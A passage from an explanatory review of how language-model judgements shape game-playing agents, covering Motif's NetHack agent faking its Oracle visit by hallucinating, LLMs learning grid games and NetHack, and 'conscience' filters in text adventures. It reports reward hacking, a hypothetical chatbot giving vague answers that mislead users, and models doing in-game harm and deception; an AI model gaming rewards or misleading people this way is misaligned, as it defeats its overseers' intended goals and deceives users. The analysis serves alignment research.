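if the discount factor γ is 0.99, or about 68 if γ is 0.999. With the lower value, the prospect of the Oracle could hardly influence the agent before a mold appeared. It would have stayed alive because living longer brought more of the messages Llama 2 liked, and the 500 would have shaped only what it did once the mold was in reach.

### An agent too weak to misbehave

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which an agent behaves acceptably when trained on either of two rewards alone but badly when trained on their sum. The results fit this description. The agent trained only on the task's reward never found the Oracle or learned the trick. The agent trained only on Motif's reward didn't fake the goal either, and played in its usual careful way. Only the agent trained on both rewards learned to fake reaching the Oracle by hallucinating.

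The phrase is misleading because it suggests that the two rewards were harmless until the researchers added them together. A toy example shows the problem. All the numbers are invented except the 500 points for success and the trick's 30% success rate, and each is an average per game after weighting.

| Policy | Task reward | Distilled reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumble about and die early | 0 | 1 | 1 |
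| Explore carefully and go down (finds the Oracle in 2% of games) | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Fake the visit (succeeds in 30% of games) | 150 | 8 | 158 |

The task reward alone already makes faking the best policy by a wide margin, so the distilled reward did not create the incentive to fake. In this example, adding the distilled reward reduces faking's advantage over honest play by 4 points.

An agent trained on the task reward alone still plays clumsily at the end because it never receives the reward of 150. Its reward is zero in every game, so training has no successful actions to reinforce. Suppose a clumsy agent fakes a visit by accident once in 100 million games and a skilled one does so once in 10,000. Two billion training steps are about two million games of 1,000 steps each. Over those games, the clumsy agent can expect 0.02 successes, effectively none, while the skilled one can expect 200.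 After the skilled agent's first few successes, the algorithm makes the actions that led to them more probable, and successes become common.

So the agent trained on the task reward behaved well only because it was incompetent. Motif's lead authors acknowledged this when they described the behaviour from each reward alone as either incompetent or competent, and wrote that the trouble comes when one reward gives the agent more capabilities. The distilled reward taught the agent to survive, fight and eat but contained nothing about what the researchers meant by finding the Oracle, so the agent used its skills to do the only thing that earned 500 points.

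This limits what we can conclude from testing rewards separately. An agent may behave well under a reward because the reward is sound or because the agent is too weak to exploit it. If the agent never earns the reward, we can't tell which is true by watching it play.

### The same request in other words

When Klissarov and colleagues reworded Llama 2's prompt, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle, as they had hoped. It was trained on the preferences Llama 2 gave under the new prompt, together with the task reward. The new prompt meant nearly the same as the first. It called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for a comment on uncertainty, and asked which message showed "improvement" towards the goal. The hint about score, monsters, gold and stairs was the same but came later.

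The success check and the weights were the same in both cases, so the second agent could still have used the trick to earn 500 points. Most likely, the two agents discovered different ways to succeed. A slightly higher reward for stairs, or a slightly lower one for corpses, could determine whether an agent's first successes came from real visits or from hallucinations.

Once an agent has a method that works, it has little reason to find the other. An agent that already reaches the real Oracle would have to stay upstairs, eat a mold, leave the next monster alone and press Enter hundreds of times before it saw any benefit. PPO, the training algorithm, reinforces behavior that has already been rewarded. The second agent may therefore have learned to reach the real Oracle as much because of luck early in training as because of Llama 2's preferences.

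Klissarov and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording, but they did not report how many training runs with each prompt produced each behaviour. If the agent had also gone looking for the Oracle in some runs with the original prompt, ordinary variation between runs would explain part of the difference. Several runs with each of ten or twenty rewordings would show how often the trick appears and whether any particular phrase encourages it.

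The same two prompts made no significant difference on the score task, whether or not the agent also received the game's reward. Many ways of playing raise the score, so a small shift in preferences hardly affects it. The Oracle check is much narrower, and two agents that pass it may play in almost entirely different ways. A researcher who compared only the scores would have concluded that the prompts were interchangeable.

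### The Oracle, sober

The researchers also fixed the task. In their new version, oracle-sober, the hero succeeds only if it stands next to the Oracle and is not hallucinating. The combined agent still succeeded, though less often than before. The Motif-only agent did slightly better than the baselines.

Adding the two rewards didn't make cheating inevitable, since the same method with a better check produced some visits that were genuine, as far as the check could detect. The lower success rate also suggests how much of the original 30% came from the easier route.

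Klissarov and colleagues think a better prompt could raise the rate. The dungeon splits into two branches, and the Oracle is in only one. The standard hint is to go down the stairs, without specifying a branch, so an agent can follow it and end up in the wrong one.

Zheng and colleagues later acknowledged that agents could hack the Oracle task but kept it for completeness, so success rates on it, including theirs, do not show whether an agent travelled anywhere. *MaestroMotif* replaced it with the task of reaching Delphi, where the Oracle lives, because a player can win NetHack without meeting the Oracle but has to pass through Delphi on the way. Although this was not the stated reason, the change should also help prevent cheating, because a hallucination alters what the hero sees and not which level the hero is on.

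### A bad check, a bad sum or a better explorer?

The simplest explanation is that the environment's designers wrote a faulty check. This fits the repaired task well, since one extra condition ruled out the trick. As in the toy example, the problem would then be a reward whose best policy was wrong from the start.

The check had been public since 2020, but no earlier agent is known to have exploited it. If it worked the same way then, the one lucky success among Küttler and colleagues' own agents may also have been a hallucination. A designer can easily add a condition about hallucination after seeing an agent exploit it, but it is much harder to foresee the need for one in a game with hundreds of monsters and items that interact.

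Klissarov and colleagues suspect a wider problem with adding rewards together, one that could also affect chatbots, whose developers often combine several rewards. The Oracle case is weak evidence for this, because one of its rewards was already faulty. But a sum can go wrong even when the best policy under each reward is acceptable. Here is an invented example in which someone asks a chatbot which common medicines are dangerous together:

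| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full answer with warnings | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| An open refusal | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| A vague answer that looks complete | 8 | 9 | 17 |

A chatbot trained perfectly on either reward alone would be candid, either answering fully or refusing openly. If it were trained on the sum, it would mislead the user with a vague answer, which ranks second on each reward but has the highest total. This is misalignment by composition in a stricter sense, because it doesn't depend on the chatbot being too weak to exploit either reward.

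*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) warns that simply adding a helper reward to a task's main reward can lead an agent away from the behavior the main reward was meant to produce. It proposes training the agent on a blend of the two rewards while an outer process adjusts the blend according to how well the agent does on the main reward. If the helper reward hurts performance on the main reward, the outer process can reduce the helper's weight to zero.

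This would not have prevented the fake visits. It measures success by the main reward, which was the faulty one in the Oracle task. The outer process would have kept Motif's reward because it raised the success rate from zero to 30%.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a reward can lead an agent badly astray if it gives even a little credit for a step that is only useful for what comes after it. Their example has three situations, which we can picture as a starting point worth 0, a toll gate that costs 1, and a treasure worth M. An agent that tries to leave the starting point succeeds with probability ε at each step. It then pays the toll, collects the treasure and returns to the start. The best policy is to keep going round, which earns an average per step of

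ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

or about 0.97 if M is 100 and ε is 0.01. Now suppose that the agent's reward values the gate at 2, because the gate leads to the treasure. Going round now seems to earn 1 per step, and standing at the gate seems to earn 2. The agent stays at the gate and really loses 1 per step for ever.

Motif's reward also gives credit for useful steps, such as opening doors, so adding it to a task reward risks leaving an agent stuck at one of those steps. The Oracle agent instead collected the reward for the goal itself without reaching the goal.

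A possible remedy for summed rewards is to make sure that a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) transforms each reward before adding it, so that the result behaves like the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good in that respect. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities:

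log P(helpful) + log P(harmless) = log [P(helpful) × P(harmless)]

This sum is high only if an answer is both helpful and harmless, so the paper compares it to a logical "and". Language models trained on it improved more than models trained on the plain sum. Some of the improvement appeared even when the trained model stayed close to the original and had little opportunity for reward hacking, so the "and" effect itself seems to help.

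In the example about medicines, however, the vague answer would still win, because it scores well on both measures. The remedy would not have helped with the Oracle either. The combined reward would reject a fake visit only if at least one of the two rewards scored it poorly, but the task reward gave it the full score and Llama 2's preferences did not cover it.

Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their makers, put more weight on the agent's ability to explore. They note that earlier algorithms had not found this loophole, and report that Motif's researchers thought the distilled reward had made the search powerful enough to reach rarer parts of the game. They conclude that nobody should assume an environment has no such loopholes, since a stronger agent may find what a weaker one missed. They give the success rate as 40% and place the Oracle between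 levels 4 and 9, details that differ from the original account.

Of the three explanations, this one best accounts for the timing. It also fits the finding that the largest version of Llama 2 led to the most consistent success on the Oracle task. Better preferences made the agent more capable, so it passed the faulty check more reliably.

Skill makes a loophole reachable, but it doesn't fully explain the trick, because a skilled agent may still find something else first. The agent with the reworded prompt could travel several levels down, which is arguably harder than killing a mold, yet it didn't settle on the trick.

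Dharna and colleagues also distinguish flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but admit that the distinction is blurred. The Oracle case fits either description. Klissarov and colleagues fixed it by changing what counted as success. They could instead have changed the environment, for instance by making the hero use a turn each time pressing Enter redrew the hallucination. The hero would then have had to survive those turns beside the monster, which might have made the trick too dangerous to be worth learning.

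The explanations overlap, but an experiment could separate the effect of adding the rewards from the effect of skill. Researchers would first train an agent on Motif's reward alone until it could survive and fight. They would then remove that reward and continue training on the original Oracle task, with its faulty check, so the agent would never receive a sum of the two rewards. If it still learned to eat the mold and press Enter, skill and a bad check are enough, and "composition" is the wrong name for the problem. If it never did, even over many runs, Motif's reward must help the agent while it learns the trick, perhaps by continuing to reward fights and corpses until the first hallucinated Oracle appears.

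## Do language models explore like people when they play the game themselves?

In small games with unknown rules, recent language models reach a first win about as fast as people do. They are still weak at NetHack, and the usual scores don't show whether they play carefully. These models choose the actions themselves, whereas Motif's Llama 2 only compared messages.

### Games made of coloured squares

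Botos and colleagues used data from 32 people who had learned twelve grid games while in a brain scanner. They then had eight language models play the same games. All eight are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

The people saw only coloured squares, and the models received a text description with colours and positions. An object named key1 in the game's code might appear to the model as ORANGE. People and models all had to find out by experiment which colours they could push, which ones killed them and what counted as winning.

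The distance in this table is the earth mover's distance between each player's times to a first win and the human times, on a logarithmic scale.

| Player | Distance from people | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 75% |
| Eight language models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% |
| EMPA, a theory-based agent | 0.49 | 64% |
| DDQN, a deep reinforcement learning agent | 3.07 | 28% |

EMPA infers the rules from what it sees, but its designers gave it the full vocabulary of possible rules and a simulator to plan with. DDQN learns each level from scratch. EfficientZero, a second deep reinforcement learning agent, also learns to predict the game so it can plan ahead. Its distance was 3.22.

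A distance of 0.28 means that the model's times typically differ from human times by a factor of about 1.9 if the logarithms are base 10, or 1.3 if they are natural logarithms. For DDQN, the factor would be about 1,200 or 22, so the language models are far closer to people than DDQN is with either base.

However, the distance counts only the levels that a player wins. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, won just 12 of 108 levels, yet its times were closer to people's than EMPA's were. DeepSeek V4-Flash had the times furthest from people's of the eight models but the second-highest solve rate, 59%. So these models work out games at roughly human speed when they succeed, but they fail on many games that people can work out. The games also varied in difficulty for people, who solved 93% of levels in one and 49% in another.

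The models also had help from the main prompt, which described in general terms how grid games work and gave hints about discovering rules. A model had to win a level twice in a row before moving on, whereas people moved on after 60 seconds whether or not they had won. Botos and colleagues trimmed the human records to imitate the models' schedule, but people had still played under a different kind of time pressure.

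### What hiding the names rules out

Motif depends on the game naming its objects. Llama 2 could favor the message "The door opens." because people have written a great deal about doors, and about NetHack's doors in particular. In the grid games, a model can't use its knowledge of what keys are for, because nothing identifies the orange square as a key. Its human-like speed must come from something else.

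More general expectations could be that source. Someone who has played any video game expects that there is a way to win, that touching an unknown object will reveal something, and that whatever killed the hero once will probably do so again. Language models could have learned the same expectations from text. Hiding the names stops both people and models from using what they know about particular objects, but they can still use these general expectations.

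It also doesn't rule out that a model's training data included text about these games. The language used to write the games came out in 2013, and a model might recognise a familiar layout even with the names removed. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot control for what the models learned in training.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they were working out the game as they played. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote long chains of thought at the start of each attempt and whenever it touched something new, but only a few words during routine moves. The long passages also became less frequent over the first four levels. A model that simply remembered the game would have had less reason to write at length when two colours first collided.

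### The second win

Once people had beaten a level in these games, they could usually beat it again quickly, taking a median of 32 steps for each later win. EMPA's median was 34 steps, and EfficientZero's was 40, although it was slow to learn. The language models' medians ranged from 45 to 88.

Botos and colleagues attribute this mainly to replaying. On the second attempt, a model often repeated the exact route of its first win, including its detours. For example, it might go to the door, then to the key, then back to the door, even after writing in its reasoning that it could go to the key first. Some smaller models repeated the old route even when other characters had started in different places.

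The habit fades in larger Qwen models and is almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it looks like a weakness of particular models rather than of language models in general. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison included the DeepSeek models and even the quickest language model took 45 steps.

A person who has understood a game plans a new route from the rules, while a player that copies its last success may not have understood which parts of that success mattered. Comparing only the times to a first win would not have shown this difference.

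### Good with advice, poor at playing

An earlier study, *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), found language-model players much less promising. It used ten games of the same kind, again with coloured squares. The researchers recruited 122 people, two of whom they later excluded, and gave each person 15 lives to solve four levels of a game. Some learned only by playing, while others also read advice from an earlier player, either a person or a computer model.

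One of the computer players was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, prompted to reason, keep notes and form plans. Botos and colleagues say it had limited success and give two reasons why their own models did better. Llama 3.1 predates reasoning models, and Colas and colleagues fit the history of the game into a single prompt at every step. The newer models played through one long conversation in which they could reread every earlier observation, action and piece of reasoning. Because both things changed at once, it is unclear which mattered more. Running Llama 3.1 in the newer format would help separate the two effects.

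Colas and colleagues also used the same Llama model in a different role, which resembles Motif's division of labour. A separate program played the game and kept 20 candidate theories of its rules. Llama's main job was to interpret advice. The program updated its confidence in each theory T with Bayes' rule:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

Here E is what the player has experienced, L is the advice, and P(T) favours simpler theories. Llama estimates P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed T would have written that advice. Suppose the program considers it equally likely that yellow squares are deadly or harmless, and then reads "avoid yellow". If Llama gives that message a probability of 0.08 under the first theory and 0.01 under the second, the probability that yellow is deadly rises from 0.5 to

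0.08 / (0.08 + 0.01) ≈ 0.89

(These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters.) The program can now keep away from yellow without first dying on it.

This program also has a form of curiosity, in that it favors collisions for which its 20 theories predict different outcomes. If all 20 predict that green is harmless, touching green teaches it nothing, but if 10 predict death and 10 predict a reward, one touch eliminates half of them. A novelty reward would be the same in both cases, because green is equally new.

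Advice reduced risky contacts and sped up important discoveries, both for people and for this program. So the model was useful when another program did the planning and acting, even though it played poorly itself. Klissarov and colleagues had relied on the same idea in 2023, when they used Llama 2 as a judge.

### Fewer actions than people

Newer models can learn some unfamiliar games faster than people. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, players must work out the rules of abstract puzzle games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It turned its observations into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state.

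The benchmark scores each level by comparing the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If people need 100 actions, an agent that needs 200 scores 0.25 and one that needs 50 scores 1.15. On the logarithmic scale that Botos and colleagues used, the two agents are equally far from people, because one took twice as many actions and the other half as many. As models improve, they may therefore explore less like people just because they need fewer actions.

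The efficiency doesn't extend to every game. Epoch AI had models play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times in a row, with the rulebook, a card database and encouragement to take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't improve over the 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. People can need dozens of playthroughs to master this game, but they would normally make some progress in 30. GPT-6 Astra is newer than all three models and may do better.

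### NetHack, from 1.6% to 40.8%

The usual measure of a language model's success in NetHack is BALROG's progress scale, which runs from 0% at the start to 100% for a win.

| Player | Progress | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 2024 | 1.57% | Average of 5 games |
| GPT-5.2 with the Glyphbox tools | 12.56% | Best of 37 games |
| GPT-6 Astra on BALROG's public leaderboard | 20.61% | Best of 5 games |
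| GPT-5.6 with a searchable log | 25.66% | Best of 10 first games |
| GPT-5.6 with a log of its earlier games | 40.8% | Best game in 10 series of five |

All but the first of these results come from a comparison in *PRO-LONG* by Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built the searchable log. The log is a text file that records every observation and action, and the model can search it with code.

Most of the figures are for the best game, so they exaggerate how well the models usually play. If a model has a 5% chance of playing unusually well in each game, the chance that it does so at least once in n games is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for 5 games and 85% for 37.

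In the series of five games, the dungeon was also the same every time. With the log, GPT-5.6's best game in a series averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without it. Kimi K3's best game averaged 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it. The log clearly helped these models learn from earlier deaths, but some of what they learned may have been where to find the stairs, an advantage people don't have in ordinary play.

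Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, removed that advantage. They ran six models through 40 rounds of practice and gave them ten new games at each stage. After each round, a model could revise the notes, strategies and small programs it took into the next round, but its weights never changed.

| Model | Average score, first 30 games | Average score, last 50 games |
|---|---|---|
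| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 improved reliably, making most of its gains within about 110 games. That amount of practice is on a human scale, since players in Hambro and colleagues' collection averaged about 31 recorded games each. Opus 5.5 still scored less than the hand-written bot AutoAscend, which averaged 10,105 points.

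### Depth and caution

A high score or a deep dungeon level doesn't show whether a model plays carefully. In *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?*, Kenny (2026) built the Glyphbox tools, which handle pathfinding and automatic exploration, to see how well language models could get through the dungeon. The best Glyphbox game reached 12.56%, but either a well-prepared hero or a weak one rushing downstairs could have achieved that result.

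The progress scale doesn't separate the two. According to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, a player's progress is the higher of two figures, based on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level reached, so going down fast is enough to raise it. The scale is also based on how often people won after reaching each point, and people who get far down usually have strong heroes. Suppose 100 people reach dungeon level 10 and 20 of them, all with strong heroes, go on to win. An agent that arrives there with a weak hero would also get 20%, although it is about to die.

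So a model could climb the leaderboard by diving, and its progress would resemble a good human player's even though its play would not. In the best single game among BALROG's first results, Gemini 1.5 Pro's hero reached experience level 4 but only dungeon level 3, so that game was not a dive. For newer models, as for Motif's agents, we still lack a measurement of the hero's condition at each descent. Researchers could get it from existing game logs, such as those Fox and colleagues released.

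### Why a careful judge can be a reckless player

*BALROG* (2024) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which models playing NetHack do things they can identify as foolish. Some left the dungeon at the very start, which ends the game, although the same models correctly answered in a separate conversation that leaving means instant death. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, which it could also identify as dangerous. Models also died from overeating even when the prompt warned them not to.

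Part of the explanation may be that a question draws attention to the danger. "What happens if the hero eats rotten food?" mentions that the food is rotten, whereas a player has to notice this on a screen full of other information. Motif's comparisons directed Llama 2's attention in the same way.

Mistakes also cost a player more than a judge. If Llama 2 misjudged one pair in a hundred, the reward model could average out the errors across half a million pairs. A player has no such protection. If it makes a fatal mistake in only one of every 1,000 decisions, its chance of surviving 1,000 decisions is

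0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

and its chance of surviving 10,000 is about 0.005%. A model could give a prudent answer almost every time and still die early in every game.

Some of the failures come from clumsy control. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, which gave models ready-made skills for NetHack, also tested GPT-5 on seven smaller tasks from MiniHack, a toolkit built on the same game. The skills raised its success rate by 55 percentage points on average, and from 28% to 97% on a task that requires finding a wand and using it in a fight. The model evidently knew roughly what to do but could not reliably do it one keystroke at a time. Each skill also stops when the hero loses health, which partly makes up for the model's lack of caution.

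Forgetting seems to matter less within a single game. BALROG's standard agent sees only its last 16 observations. Fox and colleagues gave an agent a complete log, but in its first game, when it had no earlier games to consult, it did only modestly better than the same agent without the log.

A model can even fail to use advice it wrote for itself. Singh and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classify the mistakes that models made in chess. Models that learned little often had a relevant note or program but didn't use it. The better learners used their notes more often but still made mistakes, because the notes were poor or because the models applied them badly.

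These explanations all depend on the judge being careful, but Llama 2 favored going downstairs without information about the hero's health. A language model that acted directly on that preference would take every staircase it found.

Motif's agent was also encouraged to descend, but over its long training it could learn when going down was worth the risk. A language-model player usually isn't trained on the game, so it acts directly on its first judgment about stairs. This could make it more reckless than Motif's agent, even if Llama 2's judgment was no better than that of the later models that play the game themselves. Claude Opus 5.5's improvement also fits this explanation, since its notes gave it a way to learn from its deaths.

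It doesn't explain everything, because a player who knows that leaving the dungeon is fatal shouldn't need training to stay there. Researchers could test whether the knowing-doing gap affects descents by pausing the game at each staircase, describing the hero to the same model in a separate conversation, and asking whether to go down. If the model advised waiting but descended anyway when playing, it had the knowledge and didn't use it. If it advised going down with a weak hero, its judgement was rash too.

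### Thirteen agents on an island

NetHack and the grid games can be won. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied what a language model would do in a world with no way to win. They left 13 copies of an agent called Eko, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Its conversation and the island were reset every hour, but it kept its notes.

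The agents climbed, built towers, threw cubes through the ring like a basketball hoop, and bowled the rock at cubes arranged like pins. One spent most of an hour spelling its name. After throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart of cubes as a memorial. Another laid out a different figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat, in each of 25 consecutive sessions and never stepped onto a raised platform. Agents sometimes rested, replying with a single full stop each time they were prompted to continue.

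The agents also ran experiments, and six of them discovered that a cube flies much higher if Eko throws it in the middle of a jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. When Cloos and colleagues later set specific goals, the experienced agents generally did better than new agents without notes. For instance, they put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point in an hour, compared with 3.5 for the new agents.

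This learning depended on the agents' notes. One agent had recorded that smashing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two. Notes could also hurt performance. Another agent had wrongly written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that claim.

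Written notes also helped limit repetition, as the repetition count does in Motif. The instructions for the agent that drew figures did not penalise repetition, but it began each session by reviewing a list of the figures it had already made, then chose one that was missing.

The agents had no task, but a file called SOUL.md encouraged them to explore by describing Eko as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. To measure the file's effect, the researchers ran five more agents without it and counted the different activities they took up. These agents also had a shorter system prompt, so the test changed two things at once. In every version, the software prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped, whereas a person left alone on an island would have no such prompting.

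Cloos and colleagues judged whether the agents were playing by looking for four signs that scholars associate with play in people and animals: self-imposed rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity for its own sake. A language model read the transcripts of three agents at a time, each running on a different Claude model, without being told which was which. It picked out episodes and rated each from 0 to 100 on every sign, using examples of ordinary human play as reference points. Agents on Opus 4.7 accumulated about five times the score of agents on the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

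The score is a sum over episodes, so it depends on how much an agent did as well as how playful it was. Ten episodes rated 40 count for more than four rated 90. The judge also read what the agents wrote about themselves, so a more talkative model could seem more playful. An agent that calls eight cubes "sentinels" while hopping between them gives the judge evidence of make-believe that the same jumps made in silence would not. No people spent 30 hours on the island, so the ratings compare the agents with descriptions of human play rather than with what a person would do there.

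An agent's description of its own play can also be wrong. One agent announced a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then checked its records and found that it had been grabbing the cube back before it could fly. It cancelled the juggling record and tried again under stricter rules.

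## Do language-model priors keep players from harm and exploits in other games?

Language-model priors only partly keep players from causing harm and using exploits. In text adventures, a language model's moral judgements made an agent's play less harmful with almost no loss of progress. But language models that play for themselves often use a loophole when they find one, sometimes after writing that it breaks the rules.

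Harm and exploits need separate tests because a player can cause harm without using an exploit, and the reverse. For example, a player who robs a shopkeeper does something wrong within the story but may be playing as the designers intended. Solving a word puzzle by opening a file that contains the answer harms nobody in the story, but it defeats the point of the puzzle.

### A conscience for text adventures

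*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which the player types commands in English and reads what happens. Students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every morally significant event. They recorded whether each event was good or bad, whom it affected, and how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder counts as 3, theft as 2 and attempted theft as 1.

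The games' points are a poor guide to whether an action is moral. One game rewards the player for gruesomely killing a lizard, and another gives no points for helping an old man. When experts played for the maximum score, the students marked 17.2% of the actions that earned points as immoral.

The agent in this study, CALM, already had a language-model prior. GPT-2, an early language model trained further on records of human play, suggests possible commands, and a second network learns by trial and error how much reward each command will bring in the long run. This estimate is the command's Q-value. Hendrycks and colleagues added what they call an artificial conscience, a language model trained on everyday moral judgements. It reads each command as a sentence, such as "I steal the wallet.", and scores how immoral it sounds. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent uses

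Q′ = Q − 10

in place of Q. Suppose stealing the wallet has a Q-value of 6 and leaving it has 4. The agent would normally steal it, but with the conscience, stealing drops to −4 and the agent leaves the wallet alone. A penalty of 10 is so large in these games that it works as a ban.

| Player | Harm per game | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among GPT-2's commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
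| CALM with the conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM with a perfect conscience | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The ordinary conscience cut harm, the total seriousness of bad acts that affect others, by 39%. Hendrycks and colleagues write 64%, which doesn't match their own averages. Two of the 25 games account for about half of this reduction, and harm went up in three games. Most of the remaining harm comes from the conscience's mistakes, since the perfect conscience, which uses the students' marks directly, removed nearly all of it. The language model behind the ordinary conscience answered only 63.4% of a set of hard moral questions correctly.

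On average, these agents completed less than 4% of a game, so the small loss in progress is less impressive than it looks. The experts' routes contain few unnecessary immoral acts but still have a total harm of 14.12, so finishing these games seems to require some wrongdoing. A conscience that bans every theft might stop a better agent partway through a game.

### Judging before the act

Motif and this conscience use a language model's judgement in nearly opposite ways. Motif rewards the agent for promising events after they happen and, because of its cut-off, ignores bad ones. The conscience gives no rewards and blocks bad commands before the agent carries them out. Its penalty stays the same however often the agent considers the act, whereas Motif shrinks every reward as the event repeats. As one would expect, Motif helped its agents get further and the conscience did not.

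Hendrycks and colleagues also tried something closer to Motif, subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward for each immoral act.

| Source of the judgement | Harm when it changes the reward | Harm when it changes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2.15 | 1.90 |
| Perfect conscience | 1.26 | 0.13 |

Even with perfect judgement, the penalty in the reward left almost ten times as much harm as the ban. An agent that learns from reward has to commit a harmful act before it can learn to avoid it, and it may find that some harmful acts are worth the penalty. But a reward has the advantage that it can depend on what actually happened, which the wording of an action such as "I press the button" may not reveal.

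This kind of conscience would need some adapting for NetHack, where the agent presses keys instead of writing sentences. But the game displays "Really attack the little dog?" before the attack, and a language model could answer no for the agent.

### The price of good behaviour

In 2023 Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games where players choose each action from a menu. Its labels cover 13 kinds of wrongdoing, including deception, theft and killing, as well as the pursuit of power and harm to other characters' well-being. Their artificial conscience, like the earlier one, lowers an action's Q-value during training if a language model classifies the action as harmful.

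Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, reran these agents on ten of the games.

| Player | Points, as a share of the maximum | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 |
| Agent trained on points | 29.7% | 162 |
| The same, trained with the conscience | 27.7% | 106 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 12.8% | 104 |
| Llama 2, told to behave ethically | 12.4% | 97 |

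The conscience removed about nine tenths of the violations that the trained agent committed beyond the random player's level, and the agent kept 93% of its points. Llama 2's figures are much weaker evidence, because it scored barely more than random play and may have committed fairly few violations only because it made little progress.

Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to restrain agents without retraining them. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of wrongdoing and mixed its preferences with the finished agent's:

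P(action) = (1 − α) × P(agent picks it) + α × P(classifier picks it)

Setting α to 0.5 cut violations to 100, but it also cut points to 15.6%, a far larger loss than the conscience caused. An agent that has a conscience from the start can look for ways to earn points without violations, while one that gets it afterwards has only the strategies it already learned.

When the researchers set the classifiers in the same formula to favour wrongdoing, agents trained with the conscience went back to killing and deceiving almost as much as the original agent, without any retraining. Agents that killed less also tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the alternative to a serious wrong in these games is often a milder one.

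In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) broke down the original results by type of wrongdoing. The conscience reduced ten types but increased deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the conscience's training examples did not clearly label white lies and omissions as wrong. Deception and trespassing both fell in the later rerun, so this weakness may depend on the games.

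Pan and colleagues also tested GPT-4, with and without a request to be a good and moral person. The request improved its behaviour on everything except deception, which got slightly worse. The best-behaved version had also been told not to care about the game's achievements. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, describes GPT-4's results as a sharp trade-off between ethics and success. Some achievements can't be earned without behaving badly, including one that requires the player to be very mean to a child, so even with a better prior, someone has to choose between earning them and behaving well.

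### Equal progress, unequal harm

Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TEXTQUESTS*, returned to the 25 adventures from the Jiminy Cricket study with much stronger players. Language models now chose every command themselves, for up to 500 steps, with the whole history of the game in view. Each model played once without help and once with the official hint booklets. These are the results for six of the models:

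| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 15.9 | 25.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.4% | 60.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 10.5% | 19.7% | 8.3 | 9.0 |

With hints, four models got equally far, but Grok 4 did almost twice as much harm as o3, so progress alone doesn't explain how much harm the models did. The hints doubled o3's progress while its harm fell slightly, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's harm rose by more than half. Kimi K2's low harm is weaker evidence of restraint, because it saw much less of the games.

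These harm scores are not comparable with those from 2021 because they add up over far more steps. They may also include harm that a model did as an experiment and then undid. The software saved the game after every step, so a model could attack a character to see what would happen and then return to an earlier save, as people often do in such games, but the attack would still count. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave better or worse.

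### Loopholes planted on purpose

The NetHack agent faked its visit to the Oracle by eating a corpse and pressing Enter. This hurt nobody, so a moral judgement about harm would not have stopped it. Exploits need a separate test, which is hard to run on loopholes that nobody has found yet.

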